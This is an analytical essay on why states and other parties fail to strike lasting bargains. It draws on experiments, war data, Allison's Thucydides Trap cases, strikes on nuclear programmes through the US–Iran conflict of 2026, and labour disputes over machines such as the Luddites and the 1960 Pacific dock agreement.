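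| First offers | Series 1: short game | Series 1: long game | Series 2: short game | Series 2: long game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55% | 54% | 51% | 63% |
| At least 0.5 | 38% | 48% | 45% | 61% |
| At least 0.7 | 24% | 43% | 35% | 61% |

The long game produced more fights once players had some experience. Across all offers in the second series, the difference falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.08), but it is much clearer among generous offers.

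The theory is less accurate for the short game. It predicts no fights, but players rejected about half of the first offers, partly because A offered too little, on average 0.63 in the second series. Much of the fighting in the experiment therefore came from ordinary bad bargaining. Every pair faced the same shift in power, so the experiment shows how a longer future worsens the problem but doesn't measure the effect of the shift itself.

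Players moved closer to the theory's predictions as they learned. The average offer in the short game was only 0.56 in the first series. Tingley suggests that political leaders, who have more practice in such situations, might start to behave as predicted sooner than students did.

People also honour some agreements that they could profitably break. In an experiment by the economist Sheremeta and co-authors, groups could use a procedure to resolve a conflict, and they often respected the result even though nothing forced them to. When joining the procedure cost money, conflict was more common overall, but the groups that paid to join had far less trouble keeping to the outcome, probably because people who meant to ignore the result had little reason to pay.

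### How often states strike first

Reiter's 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and counted only three as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. This fits the theory, because first-strike advantages seldom outweigh the costs of war, as Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* notes.

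Preventive wars seem to be more common. Of 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars, between 19% and 33% were preventive or preemptive, depending on the coding rules. The range is wide because researchers have to judge why a government attacked, and they can't rely on its own explanation. An essay published by the Carnegie Council points out that attackers always describe their wars as preventive or preemptive, and that most governments believe they are defending themselves.

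In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson used a statistical model to predict each state's future power and treated the predictions as a measure of what leaders expected. This let them avoid judging motives. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, another state became more likely to start a war against it. This supports the preventive explanation more directly than a count of wars does, although leaders may not have expected what the model predicted.

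*The Past and Future of War* argues that the most aggressive states are rising powers that want recognition and dominant powers that want hegemony. It treats standing as their main motive, ahead of security. It also argues that the largest wars usually arise from miscalculations about an opponent's resolve or strength.

Both findings could be true. Expected growth could double a state's risk of attack and still account for few wars, if most wars have other causes.

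### Which wars last longest

If commitment problems make settlements untrustworthy, the wars they cause should be hard to end. Data on 103 interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars allow a rough test. Nobody can observe how much leaders feared decline, so the test instead uses how much the two sides' relative capabilities changed in the ten years before each war.

With other factors held at typical values, wars that follow a small shift have a predicted median length of under two months, and only about 6% last more than a year. After a large shift, the median is about half a year, and more than a third last over a year. The predicted share of wars with more than 100,000 battle deaths rises from under 1% after a small shift to about 10% after a large one. Large shifts also delay settlement but speed up conquest. This pattern is consistent with declining states refusing to negotiate and taking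 risks to win outright.

These results support Powell's view that hidden information explains long wars poorly, but it may still help explain shorter ones. If battles reveal strength, heavier fighting should lead to a quicker settlement. It does after small shifts in power but not after large ones, although the statistical evidence for this difference is weak.

Another possible test of the information view is whether evenly matched states fight longer, since it may be harder to tell which would win. In the same data, equal strength has no clear link to the length or deadliness of a war. But equality is a poor measure of uncertainty, because two equal states may agree that their chances are even, while a strong state may badly misjudge a weak one.

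The evidence that leaders' personal interests affect war is mixed. Wars tend to be shorter and less deadly when the losing side is more democratic, which suggests that voters restrain leaders who don't suffer the harm of war themselves. But leaders seldom seem to start wars to save their own position. American presidents have been less likely to begin foreign conflicts as elections approach, and leaders who are secure in power start more conflicts than insecure ones.

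The measure of fear is crude. It is low for the Crimean War because the Russian capture of Constantinople that Britain feared had not yet happened. It is high for the war between Vietnam and Cambodia, although there is no clear evidence that either side worried about decline. The link between power shifts and destructive wars is statistically significant only when the analysis controls for factors such as terrain. Because the data include only wars, they can show which wars are hardest to end but not why some disputes become wars and others don't.

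### Allison's sixteen rivalries

The best-known historical evidence on shifting power comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, who named the danger "Thucydides's Trap" after the Greek historian's account of Sparta's fear of Athens. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from Allison's project at Harvard's Belfer Center, lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a major rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war.

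A war between a rising and a ruling power isn't necessarily preventive. In the 1520s France, the ruling power, pushed its allies to invade the lands of the rising Habsburgs, as the theory of preventive war would predict. But the Ottoman Empire was the rising power when it attacked Hungary in 1526, and so was Sweden when it invaded northern Germany in 1630. Sweden's king said he was acting before the Habsburgs could attack. All three cases count equally towards the total of 12.

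The case of Portugal and Spain better illustrates how a deal can hold. After Columbus's voyage, Pope Alexander VI drew a line dividing new lands between them. Portugal rejected it, and in 1494 the two countries agreed on a line further west in the Treaty of Tordesillas. The treaty survived even after it became clear that Spain had the better part of the Americas. Neither country could easily afford another war, but the case file gives more weight to the threat of excommunication, which would have damaged either monarch's legitimacy. The pope could punish a breach, whereas great powers usually have no outside enforcer.

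Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, argues that Allison's cases can't support a prediction about the United States and China. Allison does not define how fast or how far a state must rise to qualify. His list includes Germany's growing influence in Europe since the 1990s but leaves out the United States taking over France's role in Indochina. Researchers at New York University who re-examined the project also found no formal definition of "rising" or "ruling". They add that the project relied on a single work, *The New Cambridge Modern History*, to settle disagreements between historians.

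The choice of cases affects the result. Allison's project has listed 14 further candidates, of which seven ended in war. Including them would lower the share of wars from 75% (12 of 16) to 63% (19 of 30). If war and peace were equally likely, at least 12 wars in 16 cases would occur about 4% of the time, and at least 19 in 30 about 10% of the time. In the longer list, only one of the seven cases since 1950 led to war. Hanania lists several possible reasons, including nuclear weapons, greater wealth and better intelligence.

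Alliances might also explain which of the same 16 rivalries ended in war. According to *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap*, nine of the ten rivalries that involved alliances ended in war, compared with three of the six without alliances. Alliances may have drawn states into wars, or states that expected a war may have looked for allies.

Allison accepts that his set of cases is too small for statisticians and says it was not meant for them. The Belfer Center's *Destined for War* page adds that the aim is to prevent a war, not to predict one. But Allison has also written that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China is more likely than not. The cases can illustrate how such rivalries go wrong, but the share that ended in war, 75%, isn't a usable estimate of the chance that the next rivalry will.

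### Peace that leaves no record

Hanania's most serious objection is that Allison selected states that were already rivals. Suppose that 100 states rise and 80 of them reach an understanding with the ruling power before any crisis. Of the 20 that become rivals, 15 go to war. A historian who studies only rivalries will find that 75% end in war, although only 15% of rising states go to war. Allison's list omits Japan's economic rise after 1945, for example, because Japan did not challenge the United States militarily.

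Successful threats and early concessions leave historians little to study, as does the arms restraint that Chadefaux describes. This makes every explanation of war harder to test. For example, finding that leaders were uncertain before most wars would not show that uncertainty caused those wars, because leaders may have been just as uncertain in the crises that ended peacefully.

The causes are also hard to observe. Tingley turned to experiments partly because researchers had found no good way to measure how much leaders value the future. Some have used indirect measures such as economic growth or the time until the next election, but these can affect a country's foreign policy in other ways. A leader's views can also change. Bismarck once said that no government that thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment, but later called preventive war "suicide for fear of death".

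### Three readings of 1914

The First World War appears in several of these data sets for different reasons. Reiter counts it as a preemptive war and A. J. P. Taylor as a preventive one. Allison treats Germany as the rising power challenging Britain, but in the preventive reading Germany is declining and Russia is rising.

German leaders feared Russia's growing power, which included a large army expansion that Russia planned to complete by 1917. This fear fits the risks they took in 1914 better than it fits their restraint in 1905, when Russia was much weaker after its defeat by Japan. Levy and Mulligan (2017), in *Shifting Power, Preventive Logic, and the Response of the Target*, also consider how Russia, as the target, responded.

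Germany faced a first-strike problem in 1914 because its war plan required it to defeat France before Russia was ready to fight. Once Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, every day of negotiation made the plan less likely to succeed. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. This explains the speed of the final days but, as Fearon objected, it does not explain the crisis that led to them.

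The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, whom Tingley quotes, argues that Europeans before the First World War overestimated both the advantages of attacking and the hostility of their neighbours, and therefore thought that a decisive war or shift in power was near. The opening offensives failed to bring a quick victory, and the war lasted more than four years.

These readings overlap, because a false belief in the power of the offensive makes a first strike look more valuable and a rival's growing army look more dangerous. A German report on Russian strength could therefore be evidence of a real power shift or of an exaggerated fear. Russia's collapse in 1917 doesn't settle whether the fear was exaggerated, since the war did much to cause that collapse.

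Van Evera and Tingley also disagree about how expectations of the future affect peace. Van Evera argues that cooperation failed in 1914 partly because leaders thought the contest for Europe would soon be over, which gave them little reason to protect future relations. In Tingley's model, a declining state is more likely to attack if it expects to face its rival for a long time. To choose between these explanations, a historian would need to know how German leaders weighed the dangers of 1914 against those of 1920.

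### What the evidence can decide

The evidence is strongest against the idea that first-strike fears often cause wars by themselves. Even if Reiter had missed six preemptive wars, twice as many as he found, the total would be only nine of the 67 wars.

The commitment problem has better support than hidden information as an explanation for long and destructive wars, and the experiments show that commitment problems can cause fights even when players know all the relevant facts. But most wars are fairly short and end without either side losing its ability to fight. The median war among the 103 lasted 120 days, and 75 of them ended this way. Hidden information could explain many of these wars, but they could also have ended because leaders soon found that their publics would not support a longer war.

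The evidence can't yet show what share of wars each cause explains, because the tests lack good measures of what leaders believed and a full record of the disputes leaders settled. Misperception and fear of decline are especially hard to separate, because both can lead a government to attack a rival it expects to become stronger. They differ in whether that expectation was reasonable at the time, which archives can help establish only for individual wars.

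## When states attack a rival's nuclear programme

The history of nuclear weapons is the best record of how states behave when a rival is about to gain a technology that would shift power. A first bomb can change the balance between two countries suddenly, but building it takes years and large plants, so rivals usually have time to choose between a deal, an attack and acceptance. Governments have also released many papers about attacks they considered and then dropped, so historians can study some of the disputes that ended without an attack, which most records of war leave out.

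### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt at a deal came in June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority should own or control every activity that could lead to a weapon, from uranium mines onwards. The authority would inspect every country, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

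Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto.

A simple example shows why the order mattered. Suppose each government values a world without atomic weapons at 0.6, a world in which both have them at 0.4, having the only bombs at 0.9, and facing a rival with the only bombs at 0.1. Both prefer abolition to an arms race. But once one side has done its part, the other does better by not following, because it gets 0.9 instead of 0.6. A government should go first only if it sees more than a 60% chance that the other will follow.

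To go first, the Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners survey its territory while the United States kept its bombs and learned where to aim them. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

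A different sequence might not have saved the talks. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and the historian David Holloway doubts that another American approach would have stopped it. If Stalin valued a Soviet bomb more than abolition, no deal was possible.

### Attacks the United States considered and rejected

While the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, some of its officers wanted to use force to keep it that way. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. President Truman never adopted the idea.

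The military case for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union was weak. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, and Soviet troops could probably have overrun much of Western Europe in response. In May 1949 a committee of American officers judged that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30–40% but would not by themselves bring surrender. Washington also thought it had more time, because its intelligence analysts considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Soviet scientists tested one in August 1949. NSC-68, a 1950 policy review, rejected preventive war as unlikely to succeed and repugnant to many Americans.

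The shift in power was about as large as any in modern history, but it didn't lead to war. This is consistent with the preventive-war model, in which even a large shift doesn't lead to war if fighting would do the attacker more harm than it could prevent.

China was an easier target in the early 1960s because it was far weaker than the United States and could not strike American territory. The National Security Archive (2001), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that President Kennedy and top advisers considered bombing and covert paramilitary operations. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. Kennedy also had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, during the 1963 test-ban talks, though historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military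 strike in mind.

The main argument against attacking was that a Chinese bomb would change little. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) describes a study which concluded that the bomb need not restrict American responses to aggression in Asia, and that the United States would remain much stronger even if China had intercontinental missiles. The study predicted the same problems as before, such as border clashes and Chinese support for revolutionary wars, and recommended no change of policy. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it favourably.

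In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack its nuclear plants without provocation. But they agreed to seriously consider striking the plants if fighting with China broke out for another reason. China tested its first bomb the next month.

### What predicts an attack

To look for patterns in such decisions, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They counted a state as having seriously considered an attack if, for example, a leader authorised one, asked another country to help or argued for one in private.

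States were more likely to attack a rival's nuclear programme, or seriously plan to, if the two had a history of violent conflict, if the rival's government was highly authoritarian, or if their foreign-policy interests differed sharply. In a 2009 version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps also challenged the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers.

Some individual cases suggest that high costs can deter attacks. In the 1980s the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann reports that Indian officials feared condemnation, and that military costs helped to dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea. These cases could be consistent with the statistical study, which counts attacks and serious plans together. High costs may stop leaders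 from ordering a raid even if they don't stop them from planning it.

Completed attacks are less common, and most took place during wars already under way. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Allied commandos and bombers struck a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that supplied the German programme, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) classifies only two attacks, the Israeli raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, as peacetime strikes.

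### Two Israeli raids and a deal with North Korea

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied and international inspectors monitored. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, warned of another Holocaust if Saddam Hussein got the bomb. Begin also saw a deadline for the attack, because the reactor would start up within months and bombing it after that could spread radiation over Baghdad.

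France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid. But Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the attack and started a secret one because of it. Iraq had to use a slower, harder method and ran the new programme very inefficiently, but it was close to being able to build a bomb a decade later, when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work. The raid seems to have delayed Iraq's technical progress but made its leaders more determined to get a bomb.

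In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. Israel destroyed the reactor alone that September. It did not admit the raid until 2018, and its silence probably made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and few foreign leaders complained. There is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt the reactor, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made this very difficult.

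Iraq and Syria each had one crucial site, and neither was about to build a bomb. Kreps and Fuhrmann find that peacetime strikes caused modest delays, while wartime raids often missed their targets because of poor intelligence or failed operations. The successful strikes came well before the threat was imminent, when an attacker's legal case is weakest.

The United States faced a much more dangerous opponent in North Korea. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its nuclear accounts. They asked for special inspections in February 1993, and the next month North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, later said that officials were "prepared to risk a war to stop it". But North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and American commanders expected about half a million American and South Korean military casualties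 in the first three months of a war.

The United States and North Korea instead signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In return it would receive 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to producing material for bombs. The deal divided the concessions into stages, which avoided the problem that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. North Korea didn't have to account fully for its past plutonium until construction of the new reactors was well under way, and it would not get their key nuclear parts until it had done so.

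The freeze lasted eight years, and North Korea never finished two larger reactors it had been building. In 2002 American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium. The fuel deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

Hidden information contributed to this failure, because the inspectors at Yongbyon could not see enrichment work elsewhere. Domestic politics also contributed. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress weeks after the signing, fuel shipments often arrived late, and construction of the reactors fell years behind. Each side could then cite the other's conduct as a reason to hedge.

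A war and years of intrusive inspections stopped Iraq's nuclear programme after the Osirak raid had failed to. An attack on North Korea in 1994 could have started the war that the deal avoided. So although North Korea got the bomb and Iraq didn't, their outcomes aren't evidence that attacks work better than deals.

### Iran: the agreement of 2015 and its collapse

Iran's enrichment programme became public in 2002, and the Iranian government has always denied wanting a weapon. From 2007 Israel allegedly used sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations to slow the programme, as Horschig describes in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*. Schram calls such operations "hassling" and models them as an alternative to war.

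In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States and five other powers. It agreed to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium and to enrich to no more than 3.67% for 15 years, and it cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 for ten years. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months. Iran shipped out about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium before the other governments lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016. Those governments could quickly restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated.

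The agreement had no equally strong protection against an American withdrawal. President Obama had not submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, which would have needed a two-thirds majority. During the talks, forty-seven Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could cancel any deal.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had just presented documents that Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran archive, and argued that Iran had lied about its past weapons research and could not be trusted in future. Iran replied that it had complied with the agreement, which international inspectors had repeatedly confirmed.

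American and Israeli leaders worried mainly about what Iran would do once the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal expired, which is a commitment problem. Hidden information doesn't explain the deal's collapse very well, because inspectors could see that Iran was observing the limits. American domestic politics then created a second commitment problem, since Iran could no longer be sure that any president's promise would outlast the next election.

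Iran kept within the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. Horschig argues that the renewed sanctions led it to speed up enrichment. Sabotage didn't stop the enrichment either. In April 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, which takes little further work to raise to the 90% that weapons designers prefer. When President Biden's officials tried to revive the agreement, Iran asked for a guarantee that a later president would not abandon it. Biden could not bind a successor, and the talks failed.

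### The talks and strikes of 2025

Trump returned to office in 2025 and opened new talks with Iran that April. The United States came to demand that Iran end all uranium enrichment, while Iran insisted on its right to a civilian programme. On 12 June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time since 2005. Israel attacked the next day, two days before the sixth round of talks was due. The United States bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire took effect two days later.

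Netanyahu's government said Iran had enough enriched uranium for several bombs and had taken steps to turn it into weapons. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Iran said the attack proved that the talks had been a cover.

The BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* presents the strikes as part of a long-standing Israeli policy of denying enemies nuclear weapons regardless of distance, diplomatic damage or expected retaliation. That policy explains why Israel was willing to attack Iran, but not why it did so in 2025. Israel also had an unusual opportunity that year, because it had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and had destroyed many of Iran's air defences in October 2024. Iran would probably have rebuilt them, which would have made a later attack harder.

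In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than press coverage implied, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly. The two countries then exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024. Fuhrmann and Kreps also predicted that an attack would probably not work, since Iran had many sites and perhaps some secret ones.

The results of the strikes partly bear this out. They did heavy damage, and Trump said they had "obliterated" the programme. But Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, so the IAEA lost track of a stockpile it put at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Before June 2025 the inspectors had known roughly how much of this material Iran had and where it was. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to 24 Chasa's *Пробив в преговорите САЩ-Иран*, a Bulgarian report.

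### The talks of February 2026

The two governments resumed talks in February 2026, while the United States assembled its largest force in the region since the invasion of Iraq. Iran seemed willing to make larger concessions than before the war. Mail.ru's *Сделка под авианосцами* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Iran might suspend enrichment for up to three years and send its highly enriched uranium to Russia. Other Iranian officials ruled out exporting the uranium. Dnews reported in *Το Ιράν θα μπορούσε να αραιώσει το εμπλουτισμένο ουράνιο κατά 60%* that the head of Iran's atomic agency said the country could dilute it if the United States and others lifted all sanctions.

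On 27 February the Omani foreign minister, Badr al-Busaidi, who was mediating, announced a breakthrough on American television. According to Report's *Iran agrees to relinquish stockpiles of enriched uranium* (2026), Iran would irreversibly convert its existing stock into fuel, admit inspectors and stop accumulating enriched uranium. Al-Busaidi thought the parties could settle the remaining details within three months. The United States had demanded more than this, including that Iran dismantle its three main sites and ship all its enriched uranium abroad.

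Trump authorised an attack the same day. On 28 February American and Israeli forces struck targets across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

The gap over uranium looks small enough to bridge, since both proposals would have taken the material out of reach of a weapons programme. Each reason for failure helps to explain why the parties didn't bridge it:

- *Hidden information.* The IAEA could not confirm the size of the stock at the bombed sites or whether enrichment had stopped. A promise to dilute all the uranium is worth less if nobody can tell how much there is.
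- *Distrust of future conduct.* Iran could have used three months of further talks to hide material or repair its defences. It also had reason to fear that it would be attacked again after giving up the stock, which was one of its few remaining sources of leverage.
- *Domestic politics.* Iranian security forces had killed thousands of protesters in January, which strengthened the American case for removing the regime. Netanyahu had also lobbied Trump for a joint attack on Iran's leadership.

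The American aims also make it doubtful that a deal was possible. When he announced the attack, Trump called for the overthrow of the Iranian government as well as an end to the nuclear danger. No Iranian concession on uranium could have satisfied an American government that wanted regime change, and Iran's rulers would not negotiate their own removal. If regime change was the main American aim, the talks failed because the two sides were bargaining over different things. If it was a secondary aim, the attack was a destructive bargaining failure.

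Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, called the attack on Iran "pre-emptive". There is no public evidence that Iran was about to strike, so the attack was preventive. The IAEA had found no evidence that Iran was building a weapon, although it could not inspect the most important sites.

### The war and the deadlock of December 2026

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. A ceasefire began on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad failed within days and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. In June Trump warned that Iran would "pay the price" for stalling, and American aircraft struck again (AP, *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states*, 2026). A week later, on 17 June, the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war and lift both blockades.

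The memorandum lasted three weeks. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait. Control of the strait had become a second dispute alongside the nuclear one. Iran now claimed sovereignty over the strait, and if Iran reopened it, the country would give up its strongest means of pressure before it had any assurance against another attack.

Trump's party lost control of Congress in November, partly because of the war. Trump then called new American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in talks (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). By 21 November the talks had stalled over the enriched uranium, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Iran again refused to send the material abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security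 Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). After nine months of war, thousands of deaths and $48 billion in American military spending, the governments were still arguing over the stockpile they had discussed in February.

On 1 December Trump said the blockade was working, so "we don't think we need an agreement any longer". CBS News' *Live Updates* also quotes the speaker of Iran's parliament as saying that if Iran could not export oil from the Gulf, nobody else would. Three days later Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions in full. By then American forces had redirected at least 163 vessels, CBS News reports.

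The United States says that the war was necessary to stop Iran from getting a bomb, and that Iran has rejected every chance of peace. President Pezeshkian of Iran says his country has been attacked three times during negotiations. Iran wants compensation and a guarantee against further attacks before it resumes talks, according to the Vietnamese report *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*, published by Tiền Phong. The guarantee is harder to provide, for the same reason that Biden could not offer one in 2022.

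Netanyahu, now a caretaker prime minister, openly favours a return to war. His office denies an Associated Press report that he nearly ordered new strikes but held back because the United States would not support them. His opponents point out that major fighting could let him form an emergency government and delay his removal from office. Trump has said Israeli strikes would "make sense" once a new government is in place.

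Hidden information now matters in a different way, because each side seems to think it can outlast the other and neither can prove how much more it can bear. Trump expects the blockade to break Iran's economy, while Iran sees high oil prices and a new Congress that may refuse to fund the war. Qatar and Pakistan are still mediating. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says a proposal based on the June memorandum remains open, but Qatar's prime minister concedes that mediation sometimes reaches a stalemate, according to Infokava's *Iran in Doha* (2026).

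### How often a nuclear programme provokes an attack

Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries developed the ability to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Foreign states have deliberately bombed the nuclear programmes of only four countries that did not yet have weapons: Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and none suffered such an attack before building its first. But Fuhrmann lists serious plans to attack six of the ten: China, Israel, South Africa, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

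Covert attacks are more common. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, counts 70 attacks on nuclear programmes since 1942, including assassinations, sabotage, cyberattacks and drone strikes. Assassination is the most common method. States facing a rival's nuclear programme have therefore chosen a long confrontation more often than open war.

States have been most likely to bomb a rival's nuclear programme when the two had already fought, the rival had an authoritarian government and the attacker could expect to survive the retaliation. A large gap in power also seems to raise the risk. *Unfair Fights*, a study of new nuclear programmes, finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the two states start out further apart. This goes against the common belief that the danger is greatest when a rising state is about to catch up. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria fit the finding,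 but the United States left China's programme alone despite a large gap.

These figures do not measure the chance that an unprotected programme will be attacked. North Korea's artillery and the Soviet army helped to deter attacks long before either country had a bomb, and states that expected to be attacked may never have started a programme. The enemies of the four countries that were attacked also had other reasons to fight them. Germany was already at war with the Allies, and Iraq, Syria and Iran were all hostile to Israel.

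## How disputes over new machines have ended inside countries

Courts can enforce a contract between an employer and a union, so disputes over machines inside a country should be easier to settle than disputes between countries over bombs. Several have ended in lasting deals, usually where workers could stop something their employers needed and had a union that could sign for all of them. English textile workers and farm labourers in the early nineteenth century had no such union, and soldiers and judges ended their protests.

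### Machine-breaking in England

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines in the Midlands and the north of England between 1811 and 1816. The knitters of Nottinghamshire objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap stockings, hired people without an apprenticeship and cut piece rates. They did not object to the stocking frame itself, which was two centuries old. The law banned trade unions, so nobody could openly bargain for the knitters. In 1809 Parliament had also repealed the old statutes that restricted machinery in the woollen trade.

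In the winter of 1811–12, many hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work, raised pay by as much as two shillings a week in response to the knitters' violence, and the attacks in Nottinghamshire died down. But the hosiers, like the rulers in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise, had no reason to keep up their concessions once the danger had passed. The knitters tried to get their terms into law. The House of Commons passed a bill to regulate the trade in 1812, but the Lords rejected it.

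The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, three of them for murdering a mill owner. After Luddites wrecked John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough in 1816, he moved the business to Devon.

The Swing riots of 1830 began over threshing machines, which replaced the hand threshing that labourers did in winter, when farms had little other work for them. To test whether the machines caused the unrest, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, located them through newspaper advertisements and compared parishes with and without them. Riots were roughly twice as likely in parishes with a machine.

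That alone doesn't prove that the machines caused the riots, since farmers might have bought them where relations with labourers were already bad. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil to predict where farmers would adopt the machines. Heavy soil favoured wheat, the crop for which early threshing machines were most useful, and bad labour relations couldn't have affected the soil type. Parishes with more heavy soil had more machines and more riots. The method assumes that heavy soil had no other link to unrest, which is somewhat uncertain because wheat-growing areas may also have had more winter unemployment.

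The machines caused much less rioting where labourers could find other work, and more where enclosure of common land had already made them poorer. In a policy brief on the research, Caprettini and Voth (2018) put the total at about 3,000 riots in two years.

Some disputes came close to a local settlement. Magistrates in several counties advised farmers to raise wages and stop using the machines, and many farmers agreed. In December 1830 the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, told magistrates to stop giving such advice. The courts tried nearly 2,000 people, of whom 19 were hanged and almost 500 transported to Australia.

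The rioters may still have slowed the spread of the machines. The 2017 version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that adoption of new technology and patenting fell for decades in areas where people had rioted. The abstract of the 2020 article omits this result, so it deserves less weight than the link between machines and riots. If the result is right, both sides lost, because the labourers went to prison and the farmers went without equipment that could have paid for higher wages.

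### The sale of work rules in the Pacific ports

Dockworkers on the American West Coast made a very different bargain in October 1960. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), had won rules that kept more men at work than the employers wanted. Under the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) with the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), which bargains for the employers, the union gave up limits on the weight of each sling load, minimum gang sizes and "multiple handling", the practice of moving the same cargo more than once. The employers could now change working methods and bring in labour-saving devices as long as they respected the safety rules.

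The employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years, which, with an earlier payment, came to about $29 million. Part of the money funded early retirement, so that a man with 25 years' service could leave with $7,920. Another part guaranteed fully registered dockworkers the equivalent of 35 hours' pay a week if machines reduced their work, and the employers promised not to lay them off.

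The promise was credible because the money went into a fund instead of depending on each employer's goodwill, and because an arbitrator could rule on disputes. The union also ran the hiring halls jointly with the employers and could still shut every port on the coast. Machines reduced the number of dockworkers a ship needed, but those who remained could do just as much damage by stopping work. A knitter replaced by a wide frame had no such leverage over a hosier.

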